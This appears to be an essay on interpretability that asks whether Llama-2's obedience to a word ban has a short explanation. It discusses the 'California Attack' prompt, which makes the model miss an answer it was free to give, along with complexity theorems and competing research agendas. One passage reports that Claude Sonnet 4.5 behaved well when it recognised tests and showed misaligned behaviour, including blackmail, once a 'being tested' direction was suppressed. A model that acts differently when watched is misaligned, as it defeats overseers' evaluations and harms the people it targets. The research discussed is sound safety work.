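Irreducible systems can also become predictable when one asks for less detail. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* describes experiments that merged the cells of an automaton into blocks and looked for a rule governing the blocks. The experiments found such rules for automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including at least one irreducible automaton that can carry out any computation. For Llama-2, one could ask only whether the model will output the forbidden word, which is often what matters,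 instead of what probability it will give each of 32,000 tokens.

### The argument from quirks

The researchers' evidence for the conjecture is the California Attack, in which the words "from California" make the model miss an answer that it was free to give. Their argument, with its unstated steps filled in, is:

1. A faithful explanation of word suppression has to account for quirks like this one.
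2. The model has many such quirks, and they have unrelated causes.
3. Each unrelated quirk makes the explanation longer, so no short explanation is faithful.

Whether an explanation has to account for every quirk depends on how one measures its errors. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines the length needed for a given accuracy as

κ(δ) = length of the shortest explanation whose error is at most δ

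This length never increases as the permitted error δ grows. The error can be an average over the inputs people use, or the worst error on any input. A rule that ignores the California Attack has a large worst-case error, but ignoring the attack might barely change the average error, because few people tell a model that it is an assistant from California before asking about a bridge there. So the first step of the argument holds for someone who needs a guarantee about every prompt, but not for someone who wants to predict ordinary use.

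The evidence that the quirks are unrelated is thin. The two attacks on the 7b model described earlier, "from California" and "to Trump", both put the right answer into the system prompt. Both could follow from one rule, that some heads attend to the word the model is about to output and lower its score, whether or not it is forbidden. The same rule predicts the wrong answer. On the researchers' own copy of the model, "San Francisco" was already the second most likely answer without the attack, so it should come first once the score for "California" drops.

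Some results are harder to fit into a short explanation. A hosted copy of the same model answered "Bay" under the attack, perhaps because the prompt was put together slightly differently. The researchers guessed that "Bay" was that copy's second choice, but when they forbade "cat" instead of "floor", it answered "San Francisco". The suppressor heads also differ a lot from one another. The model may well have many unrelated quirks, but nobody has counted them or checked how many share a cause.

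A rule can be faulty without being complicated. "Lower the score of whatever you attend to" is a poor way to enforce a ban, but it takes only a few words to state. Wang and colleagues describe Llama-2's mechanisms as closer to messy heuristics than to simple algorithms. A heuristic that is messy in the sense that it often gives wrong answers can still have a short description.

The attack is evidence for the partial explanation as well as against a complete one. The researchers designed it from what they knew of the heads' attention, so they predicted a new behaviour without understanding the whole circuit. They accept that an irreducible system can have parts that are easy to predict, but in that case the attack belongs to the predictable part and provides little evidence about the rest.

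### What a failed attempt leaves open

Wang and colleagues describe their work on the heads' attention as "a moderate amount of effort". They didn't analyse the seven MLPs, and they took whole heads and layers as their units. They acknowledge that these may be the wrong units, and compare using them to translating a program back into a language that it wasn't written in and that doesn't suit it.

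The library they used to inspect Llama-2 was also faulty and had converted the model incorrectly. The converted model still produced coherent text, so they noticed only late in the project that its logits differed from those of the original. They repeated the experiments with corrected code and got essentially the same results. But an error like this could make a simple mechanism look incoherent, and another team might not notice the error.

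A mechanism can also seem to have no simple explanation until someone thinks of the right concept. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and subtract the size of the clock if necessary. The model used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Someone looking for carrying or subtraction would have found neither, and could have taken this as evidence that no simple rule existed.

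The researchers suggest that Llama-2-7b may not be very capable, and that stronger models may do the same task more cleanly. They found no California Attack on the 70b model, ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, but they hadn't looked closely at the internals of any of the three. Their conjecture about larger models is therefore as uncertain as the one about irreducibility, but if it is right, the complexity is a property of Llama-2-7b rather than of the task.

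### Why nobody can prove it by failing

A behaviour's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. No general method can compute this length. Showing that no program of up to 1,000 bits reproduces a behaviour requires ruling out about 2 × 10^301 programs. Some of them never finish running, and there is no general way to tell which. Considering only programs that finish within a fixed time would remove that problem, but there would still be far too many to try.

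An upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation is much easier to find than a lower limit, because the length of any explanation that works is an upper limit. Llama-2's weights are a very long explanation of everything the model does, so the shortest explanation can't be longer than they are. A shorter account that predicts the same behaviour lowers the limit, but failing to find one doesn't change it.

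Some recent theorems appear to support the conjecture. Rao proves that any explanation shorter than the model's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program equivalent to the model, must be wrong on some input. But nobody knows how much this length differs from the size of the file that holds the model's weights. Rao also shows that an explanation restricted to one region of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole model. An explanation of how a model obeys a ban needs to cover only such a region.

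Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system can't combine a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

log-perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ average of C(Y | X)

Here C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces a correct output Y from the input X. If the correct outputs are complex, either the model predicts them badly, with high perplexity, or the explanation is long.

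The inequality hardly restricts explanations of the forbidden-word task. The answer is one of 32,000 tokens, which takes 15 bits to name, so the right-hand side can't be much more than 15 bits. Even for a reply of 1,000 tokens, it can't be much more than 15,000 bits, or about a page of text. For a large image, it could be millions of bits. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to expect a completely faithful and readable account of an image generator, but it doesn't rule out a short account of how Llama-2 avoids a word. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

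*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and claims that the valuable part of a model is exactly the part nobody can explain. It still says that research can usefully build local causal understanding and reduce the most dangerous blind spots. Copy suppression is a small counterexample to the paper's claim, because it improves GPT-2's predictions and a one-sentence rule reproduces most of the head's effect on them.

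### The wider case against bottom-up explanation

One can doubt that researchers will ever explain large models part by part and still not claim that it is impossible. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. They argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If such a short explanation were possible, they say, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

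This is a persuasive argument against explaining a whole model in one paragraph, but few researchers need to do that. If each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b had a 20-word rule, the rules would total about 20,000 words. Nobody could keep them all in mind, but a person could look up the ones that matter for a given question. A model's size is also a poor guide to how complex any single behaviour is.

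Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The California Attack is evidence for both sides, because a short rule misses this rare case but a partial explanation helped researchers find it.

Their third argument is the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, and the pattern vanished on another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the parts it identified worked less well after a slight change in the task's format. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been roughly nonexistent and prefer representation engineering,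 which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. (Hendrycks has worked on this method himself.)

This record is a good reason to expect the next explanation to take a lot of work and to hold in fewer cases than its discoverers first think. But it isn't evidence that short explanations don't exist, because most of these projects used methods that researchers have since criticised or replaced.

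### Full understanding or useful results

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. It compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until the fault goes away. The fix may work, but nobody knows when it will stop working. Someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of predicting whether it will still work on a later model.

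The post's best evidence is that circuits have become smaller. The 2022 circuit for Mary and John has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. In OpenAI's sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity, and a person can often understand such a circuit in a day. The post acknowledges that these are new models built to be readable, which makes the comparison difficult. It also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible".

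A commenter objects that no person can hold in mind all the detail a model has learned from the world. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because a reliable answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model, such as a backup head, makes it wrong.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why its team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, and now judges its work by results on tasks with measurable outcomes. The paper's main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic researchers used one pair of prompts to compute a direction in the model's internal vectors that represented being tested. When they subtracted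 this direction, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8 per cent.

The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet, but their partial explanation was enough to show that the original result was misleading. It was not enough to measure the problem, so the figure of 8 per cent is less certain. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests, but they didn't lead it to blackmail people as the chosen one did. Without knowing what each direction changes, it is hard to say which result best predicts the model's behaviour outside tests.

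Robert Wiblin describes a similar hope in his introduction to a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda. He says that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help if other methods filled the gaps. That would still miss about a fifth of them, which might include the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

### The researcher who can recite every computation

The Llama-2 team also concluded from its failure that understanding shouldn't be the final goal of interpretability research. To support this, the team imagined a researcher who claims to have a full explanation of a company's best model. When asked why a certain prompt gets round the model's safety training, the researcher describes how the model splits the text into tokens, turns them into vectors and passes them through each layer. When someone objects that this only describes how a transformer works,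 the researcher answers that the company can trace every computation, and asks what more anyone could want.

The team thinks such an explanation has value only if it helps people develop and deploy AI safely. It considers "understanding" too subjective to be a goal, because an explanation that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. Researchers who pursue understanding for its own sake may choose methods that look good and examples that happen to work. The team therefore recommends setting a practical aim before starting a project.

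The story supports the more limited conclusion that the recital is not short enough. The recital is perfectly faithful and even allows predictions on new prompts, but each prediction takes as much work as running the model. Brevity can be measured without asking whether anyone finds the explanation satisfying. The aim still matters, because it determines what a short account may leave out. Someone who wants to know whether a ban will hold needs different details from someone who wants to remove an attention head without doing harm.

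*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers who pursue both understanding and a measurable result end up pursuing the result at the expense of understanding, so they should commit to one or the other. The work on L10H7 suggests that they don't always have to choose. McDougall and colleagues set out to explain one head, and their rule later accounted for part of GPT-2's self-repair, which had puzzled researchers. The Llama-2 team concedes that such benefits are hard to foresee. Google DeepMind also accepts predictions about the model as a measurable result, including handmade prompts designed to make it fail, so the California Attack would count as a success.

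### When to stop

Google DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory project is working. If it hasn't found an objective way to test its insights by then, it usually moves on, and it recommends at most one extension, with its own deadline. Slow or expensive experiments may need longer. Such a deadline is a sensible way to divide researchers' time, but running out of time is not evidence about the behaviour itself.

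Before stopping, a researcher should compare the logits from the research software with those of the original model on the same prompts. This takes little time and would have caught the conversion error early. The researcher should then check whether the units or the hypothesis failed. Sharkey and colleagues recommend improving one or the other when an explanation fails a test. For Llama-2, that could mean splitting the weights of a single head, such as L18H9, before giving up on all 28 heads.

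It also helps to record the length of each version of the explanation and the share of the effect it leaves unexplained. Once a rule is as long as the weights it describes, as the attention rule for L10H7 became, there is good reason to stop refining that kind of rule, though a different kind might do better.

The remaining errors can then be used to test whether the quirks are unrelated. One could collect 100 prompts on which the explanation fails, write rules that cover 50 of them, and see how many of the other 50 the same rules predict. If a few rules cover most of the second group, the quirks share causes and a short explanation may be possible. If nearly every new failure needs its own rule, the explanation is turning into a lookup table. That would be much better evidence of irreducibility than one attack, though it still wouldn't prove it.

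A researcher who stops can still use what the project found. The table applies this to Llama-2.

| Possible use | What the partial explanation supports | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts that make the model fail | It led to attacks on the 7b model that also worked on 13b | A way to find failures that don't involve the suppressor heads |
| Warning that a ban is about to fail | Attention to the forbidden word in the top heads is a candidate signal | A test on failed bans, which the study filtered out |
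| Repairing a failure | Restoring three heads and four MLPs nearly undid one attack | Tests on other prompts and on ordinary text |
| Guaranteeing that a ban will hold | Nothing so far | An account of all the routes by which the word's score can rise |

None of these uses depends on whether a complete short explanation exists. A researcher can report which methods and units failed, how much work went into trying them, and how accurate the best explanation was for its length. A researcher who finds no short explanation can say so, but this doesn't show that none exists, because it doesn't rule out the explanations nobody has tried. Likewise, a successful partial rule doesn't show that the rest of the behaviour will turn out to be simple.
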